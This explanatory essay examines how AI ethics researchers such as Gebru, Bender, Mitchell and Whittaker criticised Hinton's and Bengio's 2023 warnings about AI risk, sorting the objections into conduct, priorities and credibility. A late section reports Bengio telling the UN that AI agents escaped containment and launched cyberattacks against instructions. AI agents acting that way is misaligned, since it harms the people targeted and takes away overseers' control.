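# AI Ethics Researchers' Criticism of Geoffrey Hinton's and Yoshua Bengio's Warnings About AI Risk

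## What did Hinton and Bengio say in 2023, and who objected?

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are two of the founders of deep learning, the technique behind nearly all of today's AI, in which layered networks of simple computing units learn from examples. In the spring of 2023, both said publicly that machines more intelligent than people might be only years or a couple of decades away, and that humanity could lose control of them or even die out. Several researchers who had spent years documenting the damage AI was already doing objected almost immediately. Their objections differed, and some of them agreed with part of what Hinton and Bengio wanted done.

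### The people

Hinton took up neural networks as a graduate student in Edinburgh in 1972, when few researchers believed in the idea, according to Metz (2023) in the New York Times article *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ Leaves Google and Warns of Danger Ahead*. In Toronto in 2012, he and two students, Ilya Sutskever and Alex Krizhevsky, built a network that learned to recognise common objects in photographs. Google bought their company for $44 million, and Hinton worked at Google for the next decade. Sutskever later became chief scientist of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

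Bengio is a professor at the University of Montreal and founded Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the top prize in computer science, with Hinton and Yann LeCun, who worked at Meta in 2023. Bengio was the only one of the three who never took a job with a tech giant, according to O'Brien's (2023) Associated Press report, *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings*. He had talked for years about job losses, automated weapons and biased data. So an objection that applies to Hinton may not apply to Bengio, although press coverage tended to treat the two as a pair.

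Two of the critics, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, had led Google's Ethical AI team together. Mitchell started the team, Gebru recalled in a conversation with the Ford Foundation (2023). Google forced out Gebru in 2020 and Mitchell in the aftermath. Gebru then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and Mitchell became chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, wrote the 2021 paper *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with Gebru, Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major. The paper is about large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. It uses "stochastic parrot" to describe a system that strings words together by probability without reference to meaning.

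Meredith Whittaker had a background in labour organising when she joined the argument. She spent 13 years at Google, where she helped lead staff protests against its AI work for the US military. She left in 2019 and said the company had retaliated against her, which Google denied, according to a profile in Time. Since 2022 she has been president of the Signal Foundation, which oversees the encrypted messaging app Signal.

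### The terms

Present harms are those AI systems already cause, such as biased decisions, wrongful arrests, surveillance, exploited data labour and non-consensual sexual images. Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Some critics dispute that definition because a system that takes away a poor person's job or liberty can threaten that person's existence without threatening the species.

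Most of the critics belong to AI ethics, a research community that focuses on fairness, accountability, labour and corporate power. The AI safety community focuses on keeping very capable AI systems under human control and preventing catastrophes. The two overlap. Before 2023, for example, Bengio helped bring about the Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of AI and led an international working group on responsible AI, both of which are closer to AI ethics than to AI safety.

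### March to May 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a more capable model, GPT-4, in March 2023. Later that month the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the first of the documents people now argue about. Its signatories called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not act quickly.

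The letter's web page is dated 22 March, but the public campaign began on 28 March. Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems*, a post on a philosophy news site, reported over 1,100 signatures by that night and listed Bengio among the signatories, though Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023) gives 29 March as the date he signed. Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak also signed, but Hinton did not.

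The letter mixed several kinds of danger, asking whether machines should flood people with propaganda and automate away their jobs, and then whether anyone should develop nonhuman minds that might replace humanity. The first work it cited was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which is partly why its writers felt they had to respond.

Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) published their reply on 31 March. They agreed with some of the recommendations, such as watermarks to distinguish real from synthetic media, and said they had proposed some of them in 2021. But they wrote that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these recommendations (Fox Business, *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*). They attributed the harms to the people and corporations that deploy automated systems, and called instead for regulation to promote transparency and accountability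 and prevent exploitative labour practices (DAIR, *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*). They also called the Future of Life Institute a "longtermist" organisation (quoted in Axbom, 2023). Longtermism is the view that people should give heavy weight to how their actions affect the very distant future. Mitchell separately told Reuters that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

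Bengio's account of why he signed the letter is closer to the critics' position than the letter itself is. In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, he wrote that he did not share much of what longtermists had written, and that damage to people alive today "should not be put aside". He thought it was technically wrong to say that GPT-4 would become autonomous and threaten humanity. He said the likely danger was how malicious or careless people could use such tools in the next few years. He added that he probably would not have signed a year earlier.

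Hinton's departure from Google is usually dated to 1 May, the day the New York Times published Metz's story about it. Metz reported that Hinton had given notice in April and had spoken by telephone with Sundar Pichai, the head of Google's parent company, the Thursday before the story appeared. Hinton, then 75, had not wanted to criticise Google or other companies in public until he had quit. Prakash (2023), in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*, summarised his more immediate worries in that interview as a flood of fake content that would leave ordinary people unable to tell what is true, and the loss of jobs. Hinton also said that companies should not scale the technology up further "until they have understood whether they can control it", which is close to what the pause letter demanded.

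Hinton told CNN (2023) on 2 May that he had not signed the letter calling for a pause because if people in America stopped, people in China would not, and nobody could easily verify who had. The interviewer, Jake Tapper, also asked whether he wished he had stood behind whistleblowers such as Gebru. Hinton replied that they had "rather different concerns" from his, which "aren't as existentially serious" as the idea of machines becoming more intelligent than people and taking over.

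Whittaker responded to Hinton within days in Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*. She called his interviews an "autumn-years redemption tour" and said she heard the CNN remark as "Those aren't existential to me". Mitchell told O'Brien on 3 May that she was upset Hinton had not spoken out during his decade in a position of power at Google. She said he was "skipping over" discrimination, hate speech and non-consensual pornography to worry about something farther off.

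Objections also came from outside AI ethics. Aidan Gomez, who co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer (the design that language models use), complained in the same AP report that talk of extinction was "detached from the reality" of the systems. Gomez ran Cohere, an AI company in which Hinton had invested.

On 5 May 2023, shortly after the heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic met Vice President Kamala Harris, Geoff Bennett interviewed Hinton in PBS News Hour's *'Godfather of AI' on dangers technology poses to society* (2023). Bennett raised the complaint that Hinton's warnings distracted from misinformation, fraud and discrimination. Hinton said he did not want to distract from these "very important concerns" and wanted work on them too. He only wished to add the threat of an AI takeover, partly because he thought rival countries might cooperate on it.

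On 30 May, Hinton and Bengio joined the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind in signing a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war (Center for AI Safety, *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). Their names are the first two under the Center's *Statement on AI Risk*. A short preamble there acknowledges that people were already discussing a broad range of urgent risks from AI, and presents the statement as a way to open up discussion of the most severe ones. The statement does not mention jobs or propaganda, both of which the March letter had touched on. The same day, Goudarzi (2023) reported Bender's response that "AI bros" were shouting about a monster to distract everyone from data theft, energy use and the scaling up of bias.

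### What each man said had changed

Both men had mainly changed their estimates of when advanced AI would arrive. Hinton told CBS in March 2023 that until recently he had expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years, and that he now thought it might take 20 years or less. In interviews around his departure, he gave his old estimate as 30 to 50 years for AI smarter than people. The two old figures don't quite match, perhaps because the questions differed or because neither was ever a worked-out forecast. On 3 May he wrote on Twitter that he now predicted 5 to 20 years "but without much confidence", and that he might be totally wrong about digital intelligence overtaking people. "I have suddenly switched my views", he told MIT Technology Review, a line that Hamilton (2023) quoted in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter*. His reasons concerned how digital networks learn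 and share knowledge compared with brains.

Bengio moved more slowly. *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, an essay he wrote that summer, describes how he first looked for ChatGPT's failures and found some. Within a month or two it increasingly impressed him, and his worry grew through the winter and spring. On 3 May he told the AP that he was "pretty much aligned" with Hinton. He said the main difference was that Hinton is "kind of a pessimistic person" while he himself leans towards optimism.

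On 25 July, Bengio (2023) told a US Senate subcommittee in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* that he used to think human-level AI was a few decades to a century away, but now thought it was a few years to a couple of decades away. The possibility that it was only a few years away worried him most, because scientists and regulators would probably need more than five years to prepare. In his summer essay, he gave his old estimate as "decades to centuries" and his new one as 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence. Hinton gave the same range but only as a guess, so citing the two as agreeing on "5 to 20 years" hides a large difference in certainty.

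| | Earlier expectation | View in 2023 | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, March (CBS) | 20 to 50 years | 20 years or less | "may be" |
| Hinton, early May | 30 to 50 years | 5 to 20 years | not much |
| Bengio, July (Senate) | a few decades to a century | a few years to a couple of decades | none given |
| Bengio, summer essay | decades to centuries | 5 to 20 years | 90% |

Hinton and Bengio both warned of dangers other than AI takeover. Hinton talked about fake news, polarisation, swayed elections and robot soldiers, but on PBS he said that "many other people talk about" bias and discrimination and that he wanted to talk about a different risk. Bengio said much more about near-term dangers. In May his "main concern" was the use of language models to destabilise democracies, mount cyberattacks and spread disinformation, and in his Senate testimony he brought up biased lending and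 face recognition that works worse on Black people. The view that they cared only about science-fiction risks is therefore a poor fit for Bengio and about half right for Hinton.

### Where things stand in December 2026

AI systems are now far more capable than GPT-4 was, and many work as agents that carry out long computer tasks without a person directing each step. Hinton won the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics with John Hopfield of Princeton, according to an editor's note to Bennett and Cuevas's *Godfather of AI discusses dangers the developing technologies pose to society*. He continues to warn about AI, and on 20 November 2026 Kennedy (2026) reported in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* that he speaks of companies creating "alien beings" that could threaten mankind.

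Bengio has become, if anything, the more active of the two. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build trustworthy AI and has CAN$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). His 2023 warnings had concerned what AI systems might do. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, given in September 2026, he said that AI agents from leading companies had in recent months escaped containment and, against instructions, launched cyberattacks.

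In October Bengio (2026) published a letter in the newsletter Transformer urging staff who care about safety to leave the leading AI companies. He admitted in the letter that he had long played down colleagues' arguments that the field was building something unsafe, and he attributed this to "motivated reasoning". Those arguments were about catastrophe, and he made no such admission in the letter about the warnings of present harms that Gebru and her colleagues had been giving.

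## Which criticisms were about priorities, and which about credibility?

The critics raised several independent objections, and evidence against one often doesn't weaken the others. For example, Mitchell could be right that Hinton should have spoken out at Google even if Hinton is also right that AI may escape human control. And even if she is wrong about his years at Google, she could be right that he now pays too little attention to discrimination.

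Most of the objections are about conduct, priorities or credibility. A conduct criticism is about what Hinton or Bengio did or failed to do before 2023, such as keeping quiet when Google fired Gebru. A priorities criticism is about which dangers they put first, whether or not their fears are well founded. A credibility criticism is that their change of mind is not a good reason to believe in the danger, either because the evidence behind it is weak or because something about the speaker makes the warning less trustworthy.

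Two questions usually show which kind an objection is:

- Would it still hold if Hinton and Bengio are right about the danger?
- Would it still hold if they had spoken up for their colleagues in 2020?

| | If they are right about the danger | If they had spoken up in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct criticism | still holds | falls |
| Priorities criticism | mostly holds | still holds |
| Credibility criticism | falls | mostly holds |

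Criticism about priorities mostly holds up even if AI takeover is possible. Regulators could still be asked to deal with wrongful arrests as well as takeover. But the stronger claim that wrongful arrests are worse than anything Hinton fears gets harder to defend as the catastrophe becomes more likely and closer.

Credibility criticism can also depend on conduct. The complaint that Hinton should be distrusted because he spoke only once he had nothing to lose would not apply if he had spoken in 2020. Credibility criticism can remain valid even if the danger is real, since people can be right on bad evidence. A critic who thought Hinton's reasons were poor in 2023 could still be correct about those reasons after a disaster, but the criticism would no longer be grounds for ignoring him.

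The question about 2020 also applies more to Hinton than to Bengio. Hinton worked at Google, the company that fired Gebru. Bengio was a professor in Montreal, so any criticism of his conduct has to be about what he said or did from outside the company.

Some writers would object to sorting the claims at all. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) treats the dispute as partly a contest over power, resources and accountability, and recommends looking past the immediate claims to what each side's outlook would mean for society. This contest may explain why people emphasise what they do, but the claims still need checking, because a claim can suit somebody's interests and be true.

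A few critics also don't fit this division well. Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut co-wrote a 2022 paper on how today's AI could add to existential risks by influencing decisions on climate change and nuclear war. The pause letter's writers cited it, and she told Reuters that AI does not need human-level intelligence to make those risks worse. She takes existential risk seriously but disagrees about where it comes from. Her criticism is closest to one about priorities, but she isn't choosing present harms over extinction.

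### The statement of 31 March 2023

Criticisms about priorities and credibility are hardest to separate in the reply to the pause letter that the four researchers credited with *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* published on 31 March 2023. Hinton had not signed the letter and was still at Google, so anyone who quotes the reply against him is applying it to things he said a month later.

The Future of Life Institute's letter opened with the claim that "AI systems with human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks, and cited the four authors' paper in a footnote. Bender objected almost at once, and on 29 March Fortune (2023) reported her complaint that the letter seemed to feed the hype about AI while claiming to point out the dangers. Tegmark, the institute's president, told Reuters that citing people only meant claiming that they endorsed the sentence with the citation. This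 is a weak defence, because the four authors did not endorse even that sentence, and picked out its phrase "human-competitive intelligence" as hype.

**Priorities.** The four wanted attention on harms that companies already cause. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* listed the ones they thought most pressing: companies exploit workers and take data on a massive scale to make products that profit a handful of firms; synthetic media (AI-generated text, images and sound) reproduce oppression and damage the supply of reliable information; and power is concentrating in a few hands, which worsens inequality.

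The low pay of some workers who help train AI is a problem whether or not AI could one day take over. Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023) reports that some of the Kenyan moderators who viewed graphic material to help train ChatGPT took home as little as $1.32 an hour.

The Future of Life Institute replied to this part of the criticism on its FAQ page, which Fox Business quoted. The page listed discrimination, misinformation, concentrated economic power and damage to workers among the harms AI already causes, and thanked the scholars who had exposed them. This answers the charge that the institute did not know or care about present harms. It does less to answer the charge about priorities, because a pause in training would have left every existing system running.

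The four also objected to the idea that society must adapt to whatever the laboratories build. The letter called for well-funded institutions for "coping with" economic and political disruption. The four replied that the race to build larger models was "a set of decisions driven by the profit motive" and that people should build machines that work for them. The two sides were closer than this exchange suggests, because the letter's request for a pause also implied that people could stop the race. The four added an account of who was making the decisions and why.

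The four questioned the letter's credibility when they called its "powerful digital minds" imagined. Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* includes an earlier, blunter Twitter post by Bender, in which she wrote that nobody had developed a digital mind and that the laboratories were not in the process of doing so. This objection fails if Hinton and Bengio are right and the danger would come from something that could fairly be called a digital mind.

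They also argued, in remarks Axbom quoted at length, that describing AI systems as minds leads people to believe there is a sentient being behind the text. People then trust ChatGPT too readily and hold the system responsible instead of its builders. Since misplaced trust is a present harm, the four treated hype as a cause of harm as well as a reason to doubt the letter. Their point about accountability doesn't depend on the rest of the argument, because a company would also be accountable for a system that acted on its own.

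One sentence in the statement combines the two kinds of criticism. The four wrote that it is dangerous to "distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse". This looks like the distraction hypothesis, the claim that talk of existential risk takes attention, money or lawmaking away from present harms. But the argument also depends on the word "fantasized", because few people would call preparing for a real apocalypse a dangerous distraction. This form of the complaint therefore requires first showing that the apocalypse is not credible. Other forms do not, since two real problems can compete for the same legislative time.

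Some of the credibility criticism was about who had written the letter. Mitchell told Reuters that its narrative benefited the institute's supporters, and PC Gamer reported that the Musk Foundation had given the institute about €3.5 million in 2021. Tegmark said Musk had no part in drafting the letter. The four also criticized the institute's philosophy, longtermism.

The critics use "longtermism" to mean more than concern for the distant future. The four described a vision in which people become "radically enhanced posthumans", colonise space and create trillions of digital people. Émile P. Torres, a philosopher whom The Star's *The fight over a ‘dangerous’ ideology shaping AI debate* (2023) describes as a former longtermist, told Popular Science that longtermists had presented artificial general intelligence (AGI) as humanity's saviour. In Torres's account, billionaires then funded it,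 and the longtermists became frightened by how fast it was approaching.

That history may be right and may be a reason to suspect the institute, but it is little evidence about whether AI is dangerous. Someone who cares only about people alive today has enough reason to fear a catastrophe that could kill them within 20 years. The label also fits Bengio poorly, since he had said when explaining his signature that he did not agree with much of what longtermists had written.

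In May, People of Color in Tech (2023) made the association anyway, in an article on a Twitter thread in which Gebru called the field racist. The article noted that Bengio had written a blog post on existential risk that referred to Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whose ideas Musk and others have praised. Critics trace longtermism back to the eugenics movement, according to Popular Science. A reference to Bostrom is thin evidence about what Bengio believes. The pause letter cited Bostrom in the same footnote as the *Stochastic Parrots* paper, but that isn't evidence about Gebru's beliefs.

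The four supported the letter's call for watermarks, which hide a signal in AI output that software can detect, and for provenance systems, which record where a piece of media came from. They could easily agree on this because a watermark on a fake photograph is useful whether or not anyone builds digital minds. They also wrote that it was "indeed time to act".

### Whittaker's post about "the pattern"

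The March statement does not depend on anything Hinton or Bengio did in 2020. Criticism of conduct became prominent in May, with the coverage of Hinton's departure from Google. Thalen reports in *Google’s ex-AI chief praised for speaking out* that Whittaker wrote on Twitter that she was "not arguing w the fact that AI poses risks" but was "ceaselessly annoyed by the pattern". She wrote that women, including Gebru, Mitchell and herself, had raised the alarm years before and suffered retaliation for it.

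Whittaker's complaint would stand even if Hinton were right about AI takeover, because she had not disputed the risk. Most of it would disappear if he had publicly defended Gebru in 2020 and Mitchell in 2021. Some would remain because the pattern involves more people than Hinton. Google would still have pushed the women out, and reporters would probably still have given more space to the man they call the godfather of AI.

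The post mostly criticizes conduct, but not entirely. "AI poses risks" is a broad phrase that does not commit her to a risk of extinction, and within days she told Fast Company that the scenario Hinton feared was "largely kind of made up". She also criticized the content of the warning, writing that it was "not new or novel". Thalen quoted a Twitter user who went further and said that Hinton's concerns were "the very same" ones for which Google had silenced Gebru and her team. Hinton says that his concerns are different from Gebru's. If so, he was not repeating her warning, though he could still have defended her right to give it.

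### The same people made all three kinds of criticism

Whittaker raised criticisms about conduct, priorities and credibility in the Fast Company interview. On conduct, she said that she had not seen Hinton at any of the staff rallies at Google, or heard any support from him when the company hired a union-busting firm. On priorities, she said that war-game hypotheticals were distracting people from the handful of corporations that control the technology. On credibility, she saw no evidence that large models had "the spark of consciousness", and she pointed to Hinton's wealth and his investments in AI companies. The editors' subheading includes only the criticism about priorities, that Hinton's alarmism is a distraction from more pressing threats.

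Gebru co-wrote the March statement, which criticized both priorities and credibility. On 22 May she told The Guardian (2023) that talk of AI wiping out humanity "ascribes agency to a tool", which lets the people who build the tool pass on the blame. In August, in Rolling Stone India, she criticized Hinton's conduct, saying he was nowhere to be seen when Google fired her.

In the same article, Rumman Chowdhury, who had led Twitter's AI ethics team, said that people who fear AI catastrophe tend to be wealthy enough, white enough or male enough to escape structural inequality, and so think the biggest problem is whether AI can set off a nuclear weapon. This is probably a criticism of both their priorities and their credibility, because she explained their priorities by who they are, which is also a reason to give their judgement less weight.

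Journalists often failed to distinguish between the kinds of criticism. Fortune (2023) carried the AP's report of 3 May under a headline that "not everyone thinks the situation is so dire". This describes Gomez, who thought the fears were detached from reality, but not Mitchell, who complained in that report that things were already dire for the people Hinton was "skipping over". Meyer (2023), in *The A.I. safety debate isn’t just polarized*, presented belief in an existential threat as one extreme position and Whittaker's view as another. Criticism of conduct doesn't fit on a scale like that, because people can hold it however much they fear AI.

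Hinton's views received the same treatment. He told Rolling Stone that AI takeover was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, but that these "need to be confronted urgently". The article said he cared more about his hypothetical than about "the present reality", which leaves out the second half of his answer. Disconnect's newsletter post *Generative AI is a societal disaster* went further. It was written after a deepfake video of a politician named Connolly appeared, and it claimed that for someone like Hinton such videos are distractions from the real threat, although a flood of fake content was among the first worries he raised when he left Google.

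Some of the criticism was not aimed at Hinton or Bengio in particular. Whittaker mocked the extinction statement of 30 May as tech leaders overpromising their product, according to AI Now Institute's *AI risks leading humanity to extinction, experts warn*. That is a reasonable suspicion about the company heads who signed, but Hinton had left Google by then and Bengio had never worked for a tech giant. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes Bender describing a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" in what AI companies tell the public.

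Other critics combined the two criticisms. In August 2023 Bender and Alex Hanna of DAIR wrote in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* that wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography are the real threat of AI, and that its potential to wipe out humanity is "imagined". A reader could accept everything they wrote about wrongful arrests without agreeing that the risk of extinction is imagined.

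### Eleven claims and what would count against them

Criticisms about priorities are partly about values. Evidence can't settle how much a wrongful arrest today matters compared with some chance of catastrophe later, so for these criticisms the last column covers only the factual part.

| Speaker | Date (2023) | Claim | Kind | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bender | late March | Nobody is building a "digital mind" | Credibility | AI systems that plan and act in ways their builders cannot control |
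| The four *Stochastic Parrots* authors | 31 March | The focus should be on what companies already do | Priorities | Signs of a much larger harm that rules on present practices would not prevent |
| The four *Stochastic Parrots* authors | 31 March | The pause letter comes from a longtermist outlook | Credibility | Signatories who reject longtermism and have other reasons for fear |
| Whittaker | early May | Women raised the alarm first and suffered for it | Conduct | Earlier warnings from Hinton or Bengio, or proof that the women left for unrelated reasons |
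| Mitchell | 3 May | Hinton did not speak out while he had power at Google | Conduct | Emails or colleagues' accounts of him objecting |
| Whittaker | 5 May | Takeover talk distracts from corporate power | Priorities | Coverage, funding and laws on corporate power that grew alongside it |
| Whittaker | 5 May | The takeover scenario is "largely kind of made up" | Credibility | Experiments or incidents in which AI systems evade human control |
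| Gebru | 22 May | Talk of dangerous AI shifts blame from builders to tools | Priorities | Hinton or Bengio calling for builders to be liable |
| Whittaker | about 30 May | The extinction statement is tech leaders overselling their product | Credibility | Signatories who sell no AI and had something to lose by signing |
| Gebru | August | Hinton was absent when Google fired her | Conduct | Any public or private support from him in 2020 |
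| Chowdhury | August | Wealth, race and gender explain what "doomers" fear | Priorities and credibility | The same fears, equally common among people without those advantages |

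## Had the pioneers ignored earlier warnings about AI's harms?

Critics of Hinton's and Bengio's conduct make two complaints. One is that the two men neglected the harms the critics had been warning about, and the other is that they did nothing for the critics when Google pushed them out. The first complaint is weak against Bengio, who had been giving some of the same warnings, but Hinton had said much less. The second is really about Hinton, who by his own account decided not to comment publicly when Gebru lost her job.

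"Ignored" can also mean several things. A scientist might dismiss a warning as wrong or trivial, stay silent despite having a reason to speak up, or never take up the subject because they are working on other things, as most researchers do with most problems.

### What the critics had warned about

The best-known warning about biased AI was *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested three commercial programs that guess from a photograph whether a person is a man or a woman. Joy Buolamwini had run into the problem as a student, when face-detection software often failed to detect her dark-skinned face. She told Rolling Stone India that a later project of hers worked only once she put on a white Halloween mask.

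Developers usually test such programs on standard collections of photographs. Buolamwini and Gebru sorted the faces in two of these collections by skin type, using a dermatologists' scale, and found that 79.6% of the people in one and 86.2% in the other had lighter skin. They then built a collection balanced by skin type and gender and ran the three programs on it. The programs did worst on darker-skinned women, with error rates of up to 34.7%, compared with at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

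If five in six test photographs show lighter-skinned people, a program can have a good average score while doing poorly on everyone else. The 34.7% figure doesn't measure wrongful arrests, because guessing gender is a different task from matching a face against a police database. But it gave anyone who worked on image recognition a reason to check results for each group separately. Hinton and his students had their 2012 breakthrough in that field.

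Gebru started work on the second warning while at Google. Colleagues had asked her team how to think about large language models, she told the podcast Reimagining the Internet, and she kept hearing people ask why Google didn't have the biggest one. She asked Bender for a paper she could cite. Bender didn't have one but sent her an outline for one the next day. They and their co-authors submitted the paper to a conference in October 2020, according to *Stochastic Parrots*, an article by Sánchez García and Gasser in the magazine Science for the People.

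Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, began with environmental harm. They cited an estimate that training one language system, while automatically searching for its best design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, about as much as an average person emits in 57 years. That was an extreme case, and training a more ordinary model took roughly as much energy as a flight across America. They objected mostly to who bears the harm, asking whether it was fair for people in the Maldives, much of which may be under water by 2100, to suffer the environmental effects of large English models when nobody was building comparable ones in Dhivehi, the local language.

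They also criticized the internet text that companies train these models on, which overrepresents young people and people in developed countries. They argued that white supremacist and misogynistic views are more common in it than in the population. Collecting more text doesn't fix this, and it makes it harder to know what the collection contains. Filtering out text that contains slurs can also remove writing by people who have reclaimed those words.

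They also warned that people tend to see meaning in fluent text that has none, which could mislead the public and researchers. They recommended that developers first weigh the environmental impact and financial cost, collect only as much data as they can document, and look for research directions that don't need ever larger models.

None of the dangers in the paper's introduction involves AI escaping human control. The paper overlaps with Hinton's 2023 warnings mainly in its concern about people taking synthetic text at face value, which is close to his worry about fake content. The critics raised this concern about two years before he did.

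### How Gebru, Mitchell and Whittaker left Google

Gebru gave her account to MIT Technology Review on 14 December 2020, less than two weeks after she lost her job. A week before Thanksgiving, Megan Kacholia, a vice-president of engineering at Google Research, told her in a meeting to retract the paper. Gebru spent the holiday writing a six-page response to the criticisms she had been able to gather. She sent it on Friday 27 November and said she hoped for conversation and not just more orders. The following Monday, Kacholia replied asking her to confirm that she had either retracted the paper or taken the names off it.

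Gebru then wrote to her manager's manager that she would remove her name from the paper if Google met certain conditions, which included telling her who had reviewed it, and that she would consider resigning if it could not, according to Rolling Stone India. She also emailed women who worked in Google Brain, the company's best-known AI team, accusing Google of "silencing marginalized voices" and telling them to stop writing documents because it made no difference. Her job ended the next day. Google maintained that she had resigned, and Gebru says Google fired her while she was on holiday. "Fired" seems the better word, since she had said only that she would consider resigning, but her ultimatum explains how Google could call it a resignation.

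Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, said that the paper "surveyed valid concerns" but left out too much relevant research. Gebru replied that it had 128 citations and that she had sought comments from people likely to disagree with it. UW News' *Large computer language models carry environmental, social risks* (2021) called the paper the first exhaustive review of the literature on its subject, although UW News is the press office of Bender's university. Even if Dean was right, authors normally add missing citations in revision, and Gebru says she kept asking what she should change.

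By 15 December more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a petition that called her dismissal retaliation. Google promised an investigation but never released the results. Dean apologised in 2021 for how the company handled her exit, and Google changed some of its procedures for research and staff departures.

Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had broken its code of conduct and security rules, including by moving confidential documents out of the company. That stated reason had nothing to do with the paper, though in the weeks since Gebru's exit Mitchell had been one of Google's most visible internal critics. The published paper lists her as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". Another Google researcher, Mark Díaz, contributed the point that older people write about age discrimination mostly on blogs, which such datasets tend to miss. Gebru said on the podcast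 that his name does not appear because Google told him it could not.

Whittaker's earlier dispute with Google was over its military work. TIME traces her doubts to about 2013, when someone at the company asked her to fund a system to predict genocides and she wondered how it would define one. In 2017 she began organising against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for which Google was building AI to analyse drone footage. More than 4,000 employees signed a protest letter, several resigned, and in 2018 Google decided not to renew the contract. Google says she left by choice in 2019, which she disputes.

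Her victory did not last. Nolan (2026) reported in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that Google had signed a new Pentagon contract and that its employees now appeared to have limited leverage.

### The charge against Hinton, and his reply

Whittaker accused Hinton of a "redemption tour", complaining that he had not shown up when Gebru, Mitchell and others were taking real risks much earlier in their careers. In the same Fast Company interview, she said that senior people who don't speak out when a company retaliates against its critics are "tacitly endorsing" an environment that punishes people for raising concerns. Mitchell, in her complaint to O'Brien, singled out Hinton's silence after Gebru's ouster.

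Whittaker's principle is too strong if it applies to everyone. Tens of thousands of Google employees said nothing about Gebru, and many could not afford to lose their jobs or barely knew what had happened. The principle is more plausible for Hinton. He was a vice-president, like Kacholia, worked half-time at the University of Toronto, and had long since sold Google his company. He could have raised questions at little risk, and executives would probably have had to answer them.

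Hinton told Rolling Stone India that he stayed silent because he had no interactions with Gebru while he was at Google, and because colleagues he knew well and trusted had conflicting views about her firing. The first reason is weak, since the thousands who signed the petition can't all have known her either. The second is better, because someone who hears conflicting accounts from people he trusts may sensibly decline to say who was right about an ultimatum and an angry email.

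But that covers only the firing. Hinton could have said whether managers should be able to order a researcher to withdraw a paper without telling her who objected to it. That is a question about how science works, and he could have answered it without taking a side on whether Gebru had resigned. Rumman Chowdhury, who had not yet joined Twitter, did speak out against Gebru's treatment that winter.

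People who know Hinton offer another explanation. The Irish Times' *Why 'godfather' of AI Geoffrey Hinton quit Google to speak out* (2023), first published by the Financial Times, says he on principle never aired grievances about his employer in public. In it, Bengio said loyalty kept Hinton from criticising Google while he worked there. A columnist for the IET, a British engineering institution, similarly interpreted his resignation as that of a man who thought it improper for a senior employee to take political and moral positions in public.

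If they are right, Hinton would probably have kept quiet even if all his colleagues had thought Google was in the wrong. In that case he did not single out Gebru, since he also waited until he had left to criticize the industry's race. This does little to answer Whittaker, who objects to senior people putting the company first. When the interviewer reminded her of Hinton's remark that it is easier to voice concerns after leaving, she agreed but doubted that it was more effective.

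Loyalty also can't explain what Hinton said after his resignation from Google became public. On 3 May 2023, he told a conference that Google had been "very responsible to begin with" and had little choice but to compete once Microsoft and OpenAI released their chatbots. By "responsible" he meant that Google had been slow to release the technology to the public. When CNN asked him about Gebru the day before, he had compared her concerns with his own. He could have said then that Google had treated her badly, or that he still didn't know whether it had, but he said neither.

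The evidence therefore supports saying that Hinton "stayed silent" about the firings. He says he decided not to comment, which means he had thought about it.

Whittaker was probably right that Hinton stayed away from the staff rallies against Project Maven, and he did not sign the letter either. But he did object privately to Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, and described the conversation in an interview at the time. Brin "was a bit upset about it too", Hinton said, "and so they're not pursuing it".

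The story fits Whittaker's account, because she could not have seen a private conversation. What the conversation achieved is less clear. Hinton's "and so" implies that Brin's feelings led to the decision, but the company had also received thousands of signatures and several resignations, which are more likely to have worried it. Whittaker would say that by objecting privately, Hinton left the signatories as exposed as before.

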